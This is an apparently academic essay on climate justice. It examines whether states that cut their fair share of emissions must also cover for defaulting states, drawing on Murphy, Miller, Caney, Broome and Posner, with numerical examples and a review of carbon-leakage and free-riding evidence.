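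Horton uses this point against Murphy, although it seems to support him. Complaints about unfairness vary in strength, and people normally set aside a weak one when something important is at stake. It would be strange if this complaint always prevailed, however small the extra burden. Horton therefore rejects an absolute limit. The harm to the victims easily overrides the weak objection to an eleventh unit, but the objection to a fiftieth is strong and may be decisive, even if that unit would do a great deal of good.

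### Miller on whose job it is

Miller reaches a conclusion close to Murphy's by a different argument. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) considers a group of agents who can avert some harm together and who all know their fair shares. One of his examples is an ocean fishing agreement under which stocks will hold up if every country keeps to its quota. If some agents shirk when they could have done their part, Miller holds that the work they left undone is still their responsibility.

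Miller gives the example of a theft, which Collins discusses in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*. Bert steals Anne's money and runs away. It would be bizarre to say that a third person, Charles, must now compensate Anne. Miller says the remaining injustice is "the responsibility of the noncompliers, and only theirs". Shirkers are moral agents who have made a choice, and Miller thinks we overlook this if we treat their refusal like bad weather and pass their work on to whoever is left.

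This is why Miller treats extra cuts as a humanitarian duty that nobody may enforce. His view has some appeal. If a world court could fine states for cutting too little, it would be strange for it to fine France for stopping at 10 units while the United States cut nothing and paid nothing. France could fairly tell the court to fine the United States first. If the court let the United States off because it was too powerful to fine, France would be penalized for being easier to fine.

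The theft isn't a close match for climate change, however. Bert has already taken some of Anne's money, and Charles never belonged to a group with a duty to protect her. France does belong to a group of states that owe protection to people in Bangladesh, and much of the harm hasn't happened yet. Kugelberg and Stemplowska take a closer case from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are on the shore, any one of whom could rescue all ten. Nine adults walk away. The last one should surely rescue all the children if she can do so without too great a sacrifice, just as she should if a falling tree had blocked the other nine. People don't usually refuse to help crime victims on the grounds that the criminal ought to be the one helping.

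This shows that the last adult must help, but Miller can accept that she has a humanitarian duty to do so. To defeat him, a critic has to show that others could rightly force her into the water. They could probably force her to save one child, since that was her share from the start. If they may also force her to save more when a tree has blocked the other nine adults, it is hard to see why they may not when the nine have left, since the children need her just as much. Miller would have to say that the nine's wrongdoing protects her from being forced, and it is not clear why it should.

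Collins questions the idea of shares itself, which would affect both Murphy and Miller. A company can have duties because it has a way of making decisions, and its staff have roles that determine what each should do. "The affluent" or "polluters" cannot act as a group, so they have no group duty to divide into shares. If the same is true of the world's states, France has no share to exceed and has to do whatever is valuable enough and not too burdensome for it. One can still ask, as most writers on climate do, what each state would owe if all of them did their part, and compare that with the burden France bears now. That comparison doesn't need a group duty, so Collins's doubt is a bigger problem for Murphy, who explains the limit by saying that the duty belongs to the group.

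### Outweighing the unfairness or setting it aside

*Fair shares and others' responsibilities*, a 2008 blog post, replies to Murphy that willing people should not have to suffer because of other people's moral failings, but neither should those in desperate need, whose suffering is much worse. Someone will bear the burden when other states fail to do their share, so the unfairness to France can't settle whether France must do more.

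Hohl and Roser build on this thought, as does Schwenkenbecher. All three grant that it is unfair to make a willing state do more, but hold that the unfairness is not decisive. Hohl and Roser argue that dangerous climate change violates human rights, and that this gives willing states a reason to take up the slack. Schwenkenbecher says that what is right is sometimes "simply unfair", as when the harm to the victims is irreversible and the extra burden is bearable. She concedes, though, that a state that stops at its fair share doesn't seem to act wrongly in the same way as one that does nothing.

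Karnein, whose reasoning Shue applies to the two drowning children, doesn't think the unfairness should be weighed against the harm. Collins reports that Karnein separates what a shirker owes the others who share the duty from what each of them owes third parties. The unfairness is therefore between France and the United States, and it doesn't lower the limit on what people in Bangladesh can demand of France.

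The two replies can lead to different requirements. Suppose France would have to cut up to 20 units if earthquakes had wrecked the four missing states and nobody was at fault. Karnein would keep the limit at 20 when the four states simply refuse. If the unfairness counts against the duty, as Horton believes, France has an objection to doing more that it lacked in the earthquake case, and the limit might drop to 15. Everyone in this dispute would then require France to cut 12 units, but only Karnein would require the full 16.7.

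Karnein's answer is easier to defend to the victims. On the other view, a family in Bangladesh gets less protection because the states that failed to cut emissions were selfish rather than unlucky. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe a hospital with ten rabies patients. Someone deliberately infected five of them using a sick dog, and the other five ran into an infected dog by chance. All ten should have an equal chance of prompt treatment, even though only five are victims of wrongdoing. This is good evidence that fault makes no difference to how much victims can claim. But the wrongdoer hadn't failed to do a share of the hospital's work, so the case leaves open whether a rescuer owes less when others wrongly fail to do their share.

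### What shirkers owe those who cover for them

If Karnein is right, France still has a grievance, but it is against the United States. Finley (2023) explains this grievance in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*. He thinks Murphy and Miller misplace the blame when they call the demand for extra work unfair, because the people who create the extra work are the ones being unfair. They wrong the victims by not helping them, and they also wrong whoever has to help in their place.

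One of his examples is Italy's naval rescue programme in the Mediterranean. Italy launched it after a boat carrying about 500 migrants caught fire and sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300. The programme was credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year, but it was expensive, and Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. Italy said it was unfair to leave it to carry out the rescues alone, and the other members apparently agreed. It did not deny that it had a duty to the people in the water.

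A shirker can answer that its own default did not add to the willing states' burden. Suppose that each of the six willing states can bear to cut at most 12 units, so that together they cut 72. If one of the four shirkers had cut its 10, the total would have been 82, which is still short of 100, and each willing state would still have cut 12. Each shirker can therefore correctly say that France would have carried the same load even if that shirker had done its share.

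Finley answers this partly by drawing on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on voting. A vote for the winner of a landslide helps bring about the victory, even though the candidate would have won without it. In the same way, each default contributes to an unfair load, even if the other three would have been enough to produce it. Finley adds that the shirker must have had a fair opportunity to act well. He imagines a poisoned man and two bystanders, each holding half of an antidote that works only when the halves are combined. If one bystander offers her half and the other refuses, only the one who refuses is to blame for the death. If both refuse, both are to blame, although neither could have saved him alone. France therefore has a complaint against each of the four shirkers, but it would have none against a state too poor to cut anything.

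Finley thinks a complaint has some use as a means of pressure, though it may sound like a small return for 6.7 extra units. People outside the United States often suffer most from its climate failures, but Americans are better placed to change its policy. They can tell their government that its failure forces them to cut their own emissions or organise their own schemes. Campaigners who talk only about the harm to victims give up this argument.

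Finley leans towards Karnein's view that the unfairness should count in working out what shirkers owe to those who covered for them. Schwenkenbecher says that states that fail to do their share acquire a duty to compensate the willing states, though stronger reasons could override it. They could pay for the emissions that the willing states avoided or cover part of the cost of adapting to a warmer climate. She also suggests that the willing states could cut emissions more slowly later.

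Letting France cut more slowly later would compensate it without any payments, but this works only if the shirkers start cutting. Suppose that the ten states must together cut 100 units in each of two decades. In the first, the six willing states cut about 16.7 units each and meet the target without the other four. In the second, they cut about 3.3 each, which brings each to 20, its fair share for both decades. The four former shirkers must then cut 20 units each to meet the target. If they again cut nothing, the world falls 80 units short, and the victims of that shortfall in effect bear the burden of compensating France.

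If shirking states compensate willing ones with money, it is unclear how much they should pay. If each unit of cuts within a state's fair share costs €1 billion and each unit beyond it costs €2 billion, shirking states that fail to cut 40 units save €40 billion, while the willing states spend €80 billion making those cuts for them. Finley's reasoning favours the larger sum, because it is the burden that the shirking states put on others. If the willing states make only some of the missing cuts, people in Bangladesh will also have a claim on the shirking states. Their claim looks more urgent than that of a willing state such as France, and a shirking state that could afford only one payment should probably pay them first.

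States may never be repaid. Schwenkenbecher thinks this affects how much they can afford to do, but not whether they have to do it. A government that expects €10 billion back can do more than one that expects nothing, so the victims are worse off when the promise of repayment is unreliable.

A right to make shirkers pay is harder to establish, and Finley doesn't argue for one. Miller's view gives it better support. If a fair share is a duty of justice and others may enforce duties of justice, they may push the United States up to 10 units even though they may not push France beyond 10. But it is hard to do this without harming the wrong people. A carbon border charge is a charge on imports for the emissions released in making them. Andre and Pirlot (2024), in *When are carbon border adjustment measures just*, report the concern that such charges could shift costs from high-income countries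 to poorer ones. If France responded to American inaction by charging every exporter alike, it could harm Indian steelworkers, which its complaint against the United States wouldn't justify.

### One rescue and a whole summer of them

Murphy's limit looks worst in a single emergency, such as that of the two drowning children. Horton and Schwenkenbecher both read Murphy as saying that the rescuer who stays has no duty to save the second child. Murphy does expect that anyone inclined to save the first child would want to save the second, and he thinks they shouldn't try to lose that motive. He says we are horrified by someone who stops at one because such indifference reveals an appalling character, not because the person has done something terribly wrong. Kugelberg and Stemplowska instead read him as allowing that his limit may not cover some special emergencies, though it would cover repeated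 ones.

His explanation is not very convincing. When someone watches a child drown, we think badly of her because she could easily have saved the child and should have. If she had no duty to save the second child, it is hard to see why stopping after the first should count so heavily against her character.

But suppose two lifeguards share a beach all summer, and one of them never rescues anyone. Two swimmers get into trouble every day. On the first day, the other lifeguard should obviously rescue both. By the end of August she has done about ninety of his rescues as well as her own, and she knows he won't help tomorrow either. Her claim that his rescues aren't her job is now much stronger. Murphy's limit is most plausible as a rule for sharing a lasting burden like this one, and Schwenkenbecher accepts that fairness should have great weight in long-term arrangements.

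Even in September, though, the willing lifeguard shouldn't let a swimmer drown when she could reach him in two minutes. The long summer gives her a reason to demand a replacement for her colleague, and perhaps to quit if none comes. It also makes it reasonable to limit her total extra work, because tiredness and lost time add up, but not to set that limit at zero, as Murphy does.

States fall short on emissions every year, so their situation resembles the beach case. An extra 6.7 units a year adds up to 67 over ten years, which is a much heavier burden. But the swimmers change from day to day, and many of the people whom warming harms change over time too. Someone who loses a home to a flood in 2035 didn't benefit from the years in which France covered for the United States, and can't be expected to accept less protection because France has already done extra for years.

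Repetition also makes Murphy's limit harder to apply. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that he has to choose when to fix the shares, and that any choice looks arbitrary. Suppose ten states must cut 100 units over two five-year periods, which is 5 units each per period. In the first period four default and the other six cut their 5, so 70 units remain. If the original shares stand, each willing state owes another 5 and each shirker owes 10. If new shares replace them, on the assumption that everyone will comply from now on, each state owes 7. A willing state then cuts 12 units in total instead of 10, so it covers part of the earlier default without exceeding its fair share in either period.

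Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that duties already change with what others do, which is a problem for a defender of the limit who insists on keeping the original shares. If one adult pulls all ten children out of the water, the other nine adults no longer have anyone to rescue. Murphy therefore needs a reason why other people's extra work can reduce a duty while their shirking can't increase it. He could say that increasing a duty burdens someone and reducing it doesn't. That is a fair reply, but the size of the burden then matters again, and a small burden is a poor reason for letting someone drown.

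Neither Murphy nor Miller wants to discourage France from going further. Miller thinks it has good reason to, and Murphy would say it had done more than duty requires. Murphy also admits that his limit leaves the victims worse off than they would be if willing agents took up the slack. His critics agree that the missing cuts remain the shirkers' responsibility even after someone else has made them. The two sides disagree only about what France owes after its tenth unit. If Schwenkenbecher is right that Australia's unconditional 5% fell far short of its fair share, neither side would excuse Australia for waiting for others to act before doing the rest.

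## Simon Caney's six responses to non-compliance and who should carry the extra

If France does not make the missing cuts, the burden will fall on someone else. Simon Caney has worked on who that should be since 2005, when he proposed four duties. Everyone must keep their greenhouse gas emissions within a quota. People who have exceeded their quota since 1990 must compensate others, either by cutting emissions or by helping them adapt. The other two duties fall on the most advantaged. They must deal with the harm from emissions that polluters won't compensate for, from earlier generations' emissions, and from emissions by people who could not have known better. They must also build institutions that discourage future non-compliance.

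Caney argued by elimination that the most advantaged should pay for harm when polluters refuse to. The alternatives are to charge the poor, which would be unfair, or to leave the harm unaddressed, which would mean drought, crop failure and floods, mostly for poor people. He agreed that making the most advantaged pay treats them badly, but said they should direct their complaint to the polluters.

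This is a good argument for placing the burden on the rich before the poor, but it doesn't show that the rich must carry all of it, since they could cover part of the harm and leave the rest. Caney expected some of the advantaged to fail in this duty too. He thought others among them should then make up at least some of the difference, though there is a limit to what can be asked of anyone.

Caney used "the most advantaged" to mean affluent people, not affluent countries. A rich Indian may therefore owe more than a poor German. A state can come close to dividing the burden this way by taxing its wealthy citizens to pay for its extra cuts.

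Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, added a limit to protect the poor. Polluters must pay for the climate change they have caused, unless paying would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy pay for what he calls the Remainder, which consists of past generations' emissions, climate change with natural causes, and the emissions that poor people need. They pay more the wealthier they are, and still more if their wealth has an unjust history. Suppose two people are equally rich, but only the first made a fortune from heavy carbon emissions. Both can object that taxes slow growth and restrict their freedom, but the second has the stronger complaint because she can add that she got her money justly.

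The Remainder does not include the harm done by polluters who could pay but refuse to, which Caney had assigned to the advantaged in 2005. But his main reply to the wealthy also applies to that harm. They may object that the problem isn't their fault, but so could anyone else who ends up paying, including the victims.

In 2014 Caney distinguished two approaches to climate justice. One starts by asking how to share the burden fairly, and the other by asking who can prevent the harm. The second approach gives more weight to duties to influence other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the duty to cut emissions, or to pay for cuts, a first-order responsibility, and the duty to get others to do these things a second-order one. Introducing a carbon tax or redesigning a city could fulfil a second-order duty. How much a state owes in second-order duties depends on its influence,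 so a state with small past emissions and good diplomats might owe a lot.

### Six responses and who pays for each

By 2016 Caney had listed six possible responses to non-compliance. One is for a government to accept a weaker target. In the example of ten states, it could lower the target from 100 units to 60, which the six willing states would meet by cutting their original 10 each. Those states would take on no extra burden, but the additional warming would harm people's health and harvests, and in some places people would lose their land.

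Gardiner's *Paris in a Stormy Climate* describes a recent step in this direction. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme calculated that staying on a path to 1.5°C would take a 55% cut in global emissions by 2035, and it shifted its attention to "limiting overshoot". Overshooting by about 0.3°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would take a 46% cut by 2035, and a path to 2°C would take 35%. The programme still has 1.5°C as its long-term goal, but people who live through the overshoot bear the extra heat, and an ice sheet that collapses in the meantime won't grow back when the temperature falls.

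Reallocating responsibilities means that the willing states take up the slack, and that they pay. This is the response that Murphy's limit restricts.

A government might also cut emissions in ways that harm third parties. Normally it ought to avoid this, but some governments will cut emissions only in the way that is easiest for them. A state that refuses to pay for wind farms might agree to a dam that floods the homes of an indigenous people. Caney notes that making ethanol from American corn has raised concerns about food prices, and palm oil plantations for biodiesel in Malaysia have raised concerns about land grabs. He also cites feed-in tariffs, which pay households for the solar power they sell to the grid. Only wealthier households can afford the panels, but everyone's energy bills cover the payments, so poorer people subsidise richer ones.

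Geoengineering could have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions it as something many people would normally reject but might accept in an emergency. Blocking some sunlight could cool the planet quickly, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon, and it would do nothing about ocean acidity. Indian farmers could then lose their harvests because other countries had not closed their coal plants.

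Caney's next response puts the burden on the non-compliers. Victims of climate change could do things to them that would otherwise be wrong. Brandstedt gives the example of a farmer in a developing country who takes low-carbon technology without permission. This is probably the fairest of the six responses, because the burden falls on the people who caused the shortfall. Its weakness is that victims have little power. A farmer who copies a patented solar pump still can't make the United States close a power station. If victims did have the power to hurt a whole country, using it would also hurt people there who had campaigned for deeper cuts.

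States could also compromise moral ideals other than justice. Caney imagines flooding a place of great natural value to generate hydroelectric power. If people live in the valley, the dam also burdens third parties. Flooding an uninhabited valley harms only the natural world and those who care about it, so a willing state might reasonably try that before displacing anyone, though people who think nature has value in itself will still see a moral loss.

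Finally, states and citizens can change the incentives that make non-compliance attractive. According to International Energy Agency figures that Caney cites, governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewables. Only 8% of the money reached the poorest fifth of the population, so governments could help the poor more cheaply in other ways. Caney also likes the philosopher Thomas Pogge's proposal for an Ecological Impact Fund. Governments would pay into the fund, which would reward companies according to how much clean technology they developed and passed on. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but the scheme wouldn't require companies to care about the climate.

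Changing incentives can reduce how much the willing states have to cut. If one of the four defaulters starts to cut its 10 units, the six need only 15 each instead of 16.7 to close the gap, which saves them 10 units between them. Assuming that all units cost the same, it would be worth spending up to the cost of 10 units a year to bring this about, or of 5 units if the chance of success were one in two. But new institutions take years to build, and the harm continues in the meantime. Caney points out that a good time to act is when a power plant is nearing the end of its life or a treaty is about to expire.

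A government can combine these responses, but it can't avoid all of them. If it cuts its 10 units and ignores the missing 40, it has in practice accepted a weaker target.

### Germany and Bangladesh

Caney does not think any one of the six responses is right for everybody, partly because agents differ in how much they have relative to their fair share. He imagines one agent with more than a fair share of the world's goods, another with slightly less, and a third with far less. If others fail to do their part, the first agent should take on the extra burden before the second does, and it might be unfair to ask anything of the third. So, roughly speaking, it is reasonable to ask more of Germany than of Bangladesh.

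The other reason is that agents differ in what they can do. Germany can make further cuts, pay for cuts abroad, and fund research that makes clean energy cheaper for everyone. Bangladesh can do little of this, but it has a strong claim to use the responses that impose burdens on non-compliers. Individuals differ too. A lawyer can take a government to court, and a respected member of a community that dislikes climate policy can persuade people there whom an outsider can't. Caney does accept, following the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, that all agents plausibly have a duty to signal that they are willing to cooperate.

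To choose between the responses, a government has to compare very different losses. Suppose that a biofuel programme would cut 3 units of emissions but make food more expensive. Without it, the additional warming would ruin some harvests. Both options lead to hunger, and a principle about emissions can't determine which is worse. Caney therefore holds that the choice needs a general theory of justice, which covers climate together with poverty, health, trade and migration. He compares treating climate as a separate subject to the work of Plato's bad butcher, who hacks through the meat instead of cutting at the joints.

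Some philosophers prefer to treat climate separately from other questions of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that this simplifies the problem, and that negotiators would never finish if they first had to agree on a theory of justice. The point about negotiators is a good one, but it doesn't help a willing state that is deciding by itself, which still has to judge whether the benefits of the biofuel justify the hunger it causes.

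Caney's theory is egalitarian. Its goal is equality between people worldwide, measured by their capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and to have some control over their surroundings. He invites readers who hold another theory to use it instead, which can change who has to do more. Suppose that people in a middle-income state have enough for a decent life, but less than an equal share of the world's goods. Someone who thinks that justice requires only that everyone has enough could ask this state to take up some of the slack, but an egalitarian would first ask a richer state, such as Germany.

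### How to divide the missing 40 units

The unequal version of the ten-state example shows how much this matters. Three rich states that owe 15 units each and three poor states that owe 5 each face a shortfall of 40 units. Suppose each rich state has €300 billion a year and each poor one €100 billion, each unit of cuts costs €1 billion, and each of the ten states needs €90 billion to give its people a decent standard of living.

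| How the willing states divide the missing 40 units | Each rich state cuts | Each poor state cuts | Each poor state has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 21.7 | 11.7 | €88.3 billion |
| In proportion to wealth | 25 | 8.3 | €91.7 billion |
| In proportion to what each can spare | 28 | 5.3 | €94.7 billion |
| Rich states only | 28.3 | 5 | €95 billion |

An equal split of the 40 units pushes the poor states below €90 billion. A split in proportion to wealth keeps them above that level, but takes two thirds of the €5 billion each had to spare after paying for its original 5 units. A rich state had €195 billion to spare after paying for its 15. If the states divide the 40 units in proportion to what they had to spare, each rich state takes on 13 more and each poor one a third of a unit. Caney would probably exempt the poor states entirely, since they had much less than an equal share of wealth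 before anyone defaulted.

On any version that protects a decent standard of living, a poor state's duty to pay stops at 10 units, because paying for 10 leaves it with €90 billion. If a decent life there took €97 billion instead, the state would have to pay for only 3 units. Stopping there would not make it a defaulter, since on Caney's view the original figure of 5 was too high. The wealthy would owe the other 2.

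These limits apply to what a poor state pays, and it may still be a good place to make cuts. If solar power is cheap to build there, the poor state could cut 15 units and have rich states pay for 10 of them. Caney also thinks it would be wrong for poor countries to choose a high-emission path if they could develop cleanly without great sacrifice, which partly answers Knight's worry that Caney asks very little of the poor.

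Caney would also divide the burden unequally among the rich states if one of them owed its wealth to slavery or to land taken from indigenous peoples. He gives no formula. If that state's share were twice each of the others', for example, it would take on 20 of the missing 40 units and the other two 10 each.

Protecting the poor becomes harder as more rich states default. If all five defaulted, the five poor states could cut at most 10 units each without falling below €90 billion, for a total of half the target. Nearly every scholar of climate justice accepts that the very badly off should not bear the costs of mitigation. In a 2023 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Alex McLaughlin argues that this principle is increasingly in tension with successful mitigation because rich states keep defaulting. Many of the people whom the additional warming will hurt are also very poor, so a rule that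 protects poor people from the costs of cuts can leave other poor people exposed to floods.

### Sending the bill to later generations

The philosopher John Broome suggested in 2012 that people alive now should cut emissions and pass the cost on to future people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that an effective climate treaty matters most, and that governments won't sign one if they have to pay for it.

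They could pass on the cost by borrowing, or by leaving behind less of something else. Suppose a government spends €100 billion on clean power stations and €100 billion less on roads. The roads would have been worth €200 billion to the next generation, and the power stations spare it €300 billion of climate damage, so it is €100 billion better off than if the government had built the roads and kept burning coal. It would have been €300 billion better off if the present generation had paid for the power stations by consuming less. Broome accepts that it is unjust to deprive later people of the €200 billion difference, but thinks this is better than having no treaty.

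Caney gives two reasons against leaving climate change to later, richer generations. Preventing it costs less than adapting to it afterwards, and some of the harm will be impossible to adapt to. Both are good reasons not to postpone the cuts, but they barely count against Broome's proposal, which is to make the cuts now and postpone only the payment.

Which future people bear the cost matters more. If Germany borrows, the debt will be repaid by future Germans, who will probably be richer than Germans are today. If Germany instead cuts its investment in poor countries, the cost will fall on people there, who may be worse off than Germans are now. Broome's proposal is therefore easier to accept when each state's own future citizens bear the cost. Even then, the proposal depends on continued growth, which climate change could slow.

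The proposal is also easier to justify for defaulters than for willing states. Broome excuses the injustice on the grounds that governments won't act if they have to pay. France will cut its first 10 units anyway, so it lacks that excuse for passing on their cost. But if French voters would accept only 12 units of cuts at their own expense, and 16.7 if France borrowed for the rest, people in Bangladesh would be better off if it borrowed.

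### A treaty that leaves no state worse off

The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach also start from what governments will accept. In their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*, they argue that a treaty is feasible only if it leaves no signatory worse off. They think this is possible because they expect a good treaty's benefits to exceed its costs.

Suppose a rich, cool country would have to spend €40 billion under a treaty and would avoid €25 billion of damage. A poor country on a low coast would spend €5 billion and avoid €60 billion of damage. Together they gain €40 billion, but the rich country loses €15 billion and refuses to sign. The poor country has to pay it at least €15 billion to get it to sign. If it pays exactly that, the rich country breaks even and the poor one is still €40 billion better off than without a treaty.

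Many people will find this outcome outrageous, because a poor victim is paying a rich polluter to stop. A rich country that bargained hard could even take nearly all of the benefit, since the poor country would gain something from any payment below €55 billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Posner and Weisbach recognise this danger. It arises partly because they measure each state's gains and losses against a world without a treaty, in which the polluter goes on polluting for free. Shue would say that the rich country has no right to that starting point, and that threatening to return to it is the bullying he condemned in 1994.

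Posner and Weisbach can grant all this, because their claim is about what states will sign. In *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, Posner welcomes Caney's concern with feasibility but thinks he "waters it down beyond recognition". As Posner reports the argument, Caney says that voters who would punish a government for joining a fair but costly treaty have a duty not to. Posner replies that voters don't recognise any such duty, so nothing has changed. He thinks they will at best put up with a treaty that prevents more harm than it costs them. As evidence, he cites the European Union's retreat on climate rules at the time he was writing.

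European emissions have since fallen, even though the United States has left the Paris Agreement. This counts only slightly against Posner, who could answer that the cuts were in Europe's own interest. He also requires a treaty to make each state better off "by its own lights". A treaty that costs a country money could meet this requirement if the country's voters care enough about people in Bangladesh, though Posner assumes that few do.

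Even if Posner is right about most countries, his requirement concerns what defaulters will sign and leaves open what a willing state should do. If France is prepared to cut 14 units at a loss, it can do so without American consent. The requirement is most useful to France as advice on approaching the United States, because an offer that benefits Americans is more likely to succeed than an appeal to what they owe. But if France pays the Americans to cut emissions, it is still taking up the slack, because it bears a cost that they should bear.

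### How much guidance Caney gives

Caney's account may not be enough to settle whether a state should cut 12 units or 16.7. He lists the options and explains how to think about them, but he neither ranks them nor limits the extra burden. He thinks it would be quixotic to work out what every agent should do, so he gives examples. Scientists should work on clean energy, economists should campaign against fossil fuel subsidies, and people who can show others what life without fossil fuels would be like should do so. This advice is sensible, but most of it would be just as good if every state were doing its share.

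Brandstedt finds the practical implications of the whole literature unclear, and wonders whether it is too far removed from climate politics to be useful. Caney's method requires an agent to have a fairly complete theory of justice before choosing a response. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf objects that climate change is too urgent to wait for such a theory, and proposes relying on the norms that states accepted in the UN climate convention. Brandstedt replies that Caney already has a theory, and that the convention's norms are too vague to settle much. Both replies seem right. Caney's theory settles some questions, such as whether the poor states in the example should take on any of the missing 40 units, but it is much less helpful on how much the rich states must do.

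Brandstedt also mentions Aaron Maltais, who thinks that almost no state complies, so the usual picture of a few shirkers among many compliers is misleading. He would start with steps that are costly now but make an effective international response possible later. He wants the economically powerful states to take them first, because they are the ones that can change how the world economy works. For Germany, lowering the price of clean technology would then matter more than calculating its exact share of the American shortfall.

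Brandstedt also worries about motivation. If one of two younger siblings gives up on a joint task and leaves the other to do it all, the other may well give up too. A government that asks its citizens to make up for American failures could likewise lose their support for the cuts they already owed. Caney's answer since 2005 has been to build institutions that make default less common, so that willing states have less to make up for. Until those exist, a government about to raise its cuts from 10 units to 16.7 should consider whether its voters will still support the first 10 after the next election.

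## Whether extra cuts by willing states reduce global emissions

Suppose France makes its extra 6.7 units of cuts by closing steelworks, and the customers buy the same steel from American plants that emit just as much. American emissions then rise by as much as French emissions fall, and people in Bangladesh are no safer. If extra cuts usually end this way, France has no duty to make them, because they cost a lot and protect nobody. Schwenkenbecher's case for taking up the slack would then fail, because its second premise is that each extra cut reduces the harm whatever the defaulting states do.

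This objection weakens the case for the extra cuts more than the case for the first 10 units. If Shue is right that a state wrongs others by exceeding its fair share, France can't excuse its excess by saying that someone else would have emitted the same amount, any more than a thief can excuse a theft that way. But France's only reason to cut more than 10 units is to protect the victims, so the case for the extra cuts depends heavily on how much protection they provide.

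### Emissions that move abroad

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that a cut at home causes, given as a fraction of that cut. The effect on world emissions is then:

net cut = home cut × (1 − leakage rate)

With a leakage rate of 20%, 10 extra units of cuts at home lower world emissions by 10 × 0.8 = 8 units, so a state must cut 12.5 units to get a net cut of 10. If the same rate applied to all the cuts by the six willing states, each would have to cut about 20.8 units to close the gap, instead of 16.7. Leakage below 100% therefore makes a given net cut more expensive, but extra cuts still lower world emissions. At 100% they have no net effect, and above 100% they raise world emissions, which could happen if the foreign plants burned much more coal per tonne of steel than the French ones.

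Emissions can move abroad through trade. A carbon price raises the cost of making steel in France, so French mills lose orders to mills elsewhere, and companies may eventually build new plants in countries without a carbon price. Emissions can also move through fuel prices. When France burns less coal and gas, world demand falls, the price drops a little, and buyers in other countries burn more. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes both channels and a third that works in the opposite direction. If the carbon price leads French companies to develop cleaner methods and foreign companies copy them, emissions abroad fall too, and the leakage rate can be negative.

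Chen and colleagues reviewed research on emissions trading systems, in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Across 25 of the studies that used economic models to predict leakage, the average rate was 27%, and the estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. At the average rate, cutting 10 extra units would lower global emissions by 7.3. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than models of a single industry or fuel, probably because they include more of the adjustments that reduce leakage.

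The predicted leakage rate also falls as more states take part, by nearly 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions covered. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's efforts. Six willing states that act together will therefore lose a smaller share of their cuts to leakage than France would alone.

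Other researchers have looked for leakage in what companies did. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies of international trade and found an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did find that emissions trading systems had pushed investment elsewhere, based on 25 estimates from four studies of French, German and Chinese companies. Some of those studies count new subsidiaries, though, so a small office counts as much as a large smelter.

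The trade result is only partly reassuring. Most of the European evidence comes from years when the EU gave exposed industries many of their permits free. Bruckner, Edenhofer and colleagues think the free permits are one reason leakage has been so low, and that it might not stay low. Studies of individual companies also can't detect leakage through fuel prices, because a fall in the oil price affects every buyer in the world at once. The models include this effect, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. A leakage rate between 10% and 30% seems a reasonable guess for a large group of states, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the rate is usually near 100%.

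Leakage can be worse between neighbours that share a power grid. When Germany closes a coal plant, coal plants in other EU countries can sell more electricity to fill the gap, as the economist Grischa Perino and colleagues at CLICCS (2025), a climate research cluster in Hamburg, point out. If those plants are less efficient, total emissions could rise. Another company can also use the closed plant's emission permits unless somebody cancels them. Perino thinks that the German phase-out does help the climate since the EU changed its rules in 2023. Whether it helps as much as the German figures suggest depends partly on EU rules.

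France needs to know how much its eleventh unit leaks, which could differ from the average if, for example, the leakage rate rises as a state pushes its industry harder. Chen and colleagues found no sign of such a rise in the models, where neither a higher carbon price nor a tougher target was associated with a higher rate. But few real carbon prices have been high enough to test this.

### Free-riding on other states' cuts

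Leakage can happen even if no government changes its policy. A government might also decide to cut emissions less because France is cutting more. The economist Michael Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, worked out when a government would do this. Critics raise a similar worry about rivals when a careful AI developer slows down.

A simple version has two states, which cut *a*₁ and *a*₂ units. Each gains β*A* − ½γ*A*² from the total cut *A*, and each pays ½*ca*² for its own cut *a*. Here β is the value of the very first unit to each state, γ is how fast the value of another unit falls as the total grows, and *c* is how fast the cost of another unit rises. If the second state cares only about itself, it goes on cutting until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

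*ca*₂ = β − γ(*a*₁ + *a*₂), so *a*₂ = (β − γ*a*₁) ÷ (*c* + γ)

For each extra unit that the first state cuts, the second cuts γ ÷ (*c* + γ) units less. Suppose that β is 50, γ is 1 and *c* is 4. If the first state cuts 10 units, the second cuts 8. If the first cuts 20, the second cuts 6, so the 10 extra units raise the total by 8. If γ is zero, the second state cuts β ÷ *c* units whatever the first does, so the total rises by the full amount of any extra cut.

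The loss is always less than the extra cut because *c* is above zero, but it grows with the number of states that respond. With the same figures, four such states would together cancel 5 of the 10 units, and 36 would cancel 9.

The four defaulters in the ten-state example cut nothing, so they can't respond to French cuts by cutting less, although steel orders could still move to them from France. The states that might cut less are those that cut emissions for their own benefit and would be glad to have another state do it instead.

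The size of γ depends on how climate damage grows with warming. If every tonne did the same damage however warm the world was, γ would be zero. Most people expect damage to speed up as the world warms, which makes γ positive, because each cut leaves the world slightly cooler and so reduces the benefit of the next. But warming depends on carbon dioxide that has built up over many decades, so one country's extra cuts over a few years have little effect on temperature and therefore on what another state gains from its next cut. The free-riding Hoel describes is probably weak in any one year, though it could add up if many states responded for a long time.

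Accelerating damage also gives a willing state a reason to do more. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, consider a government that counts everyone's welfare while all the others count only their own citizens'. If damage accelerates, this government should set a higher carbon price than would be best if every government cared about everyone. Because the others cut too little, the world gets hotter, and each further cut then prevents more harm. This case for taking up the slack doesn't depend on fair shares.

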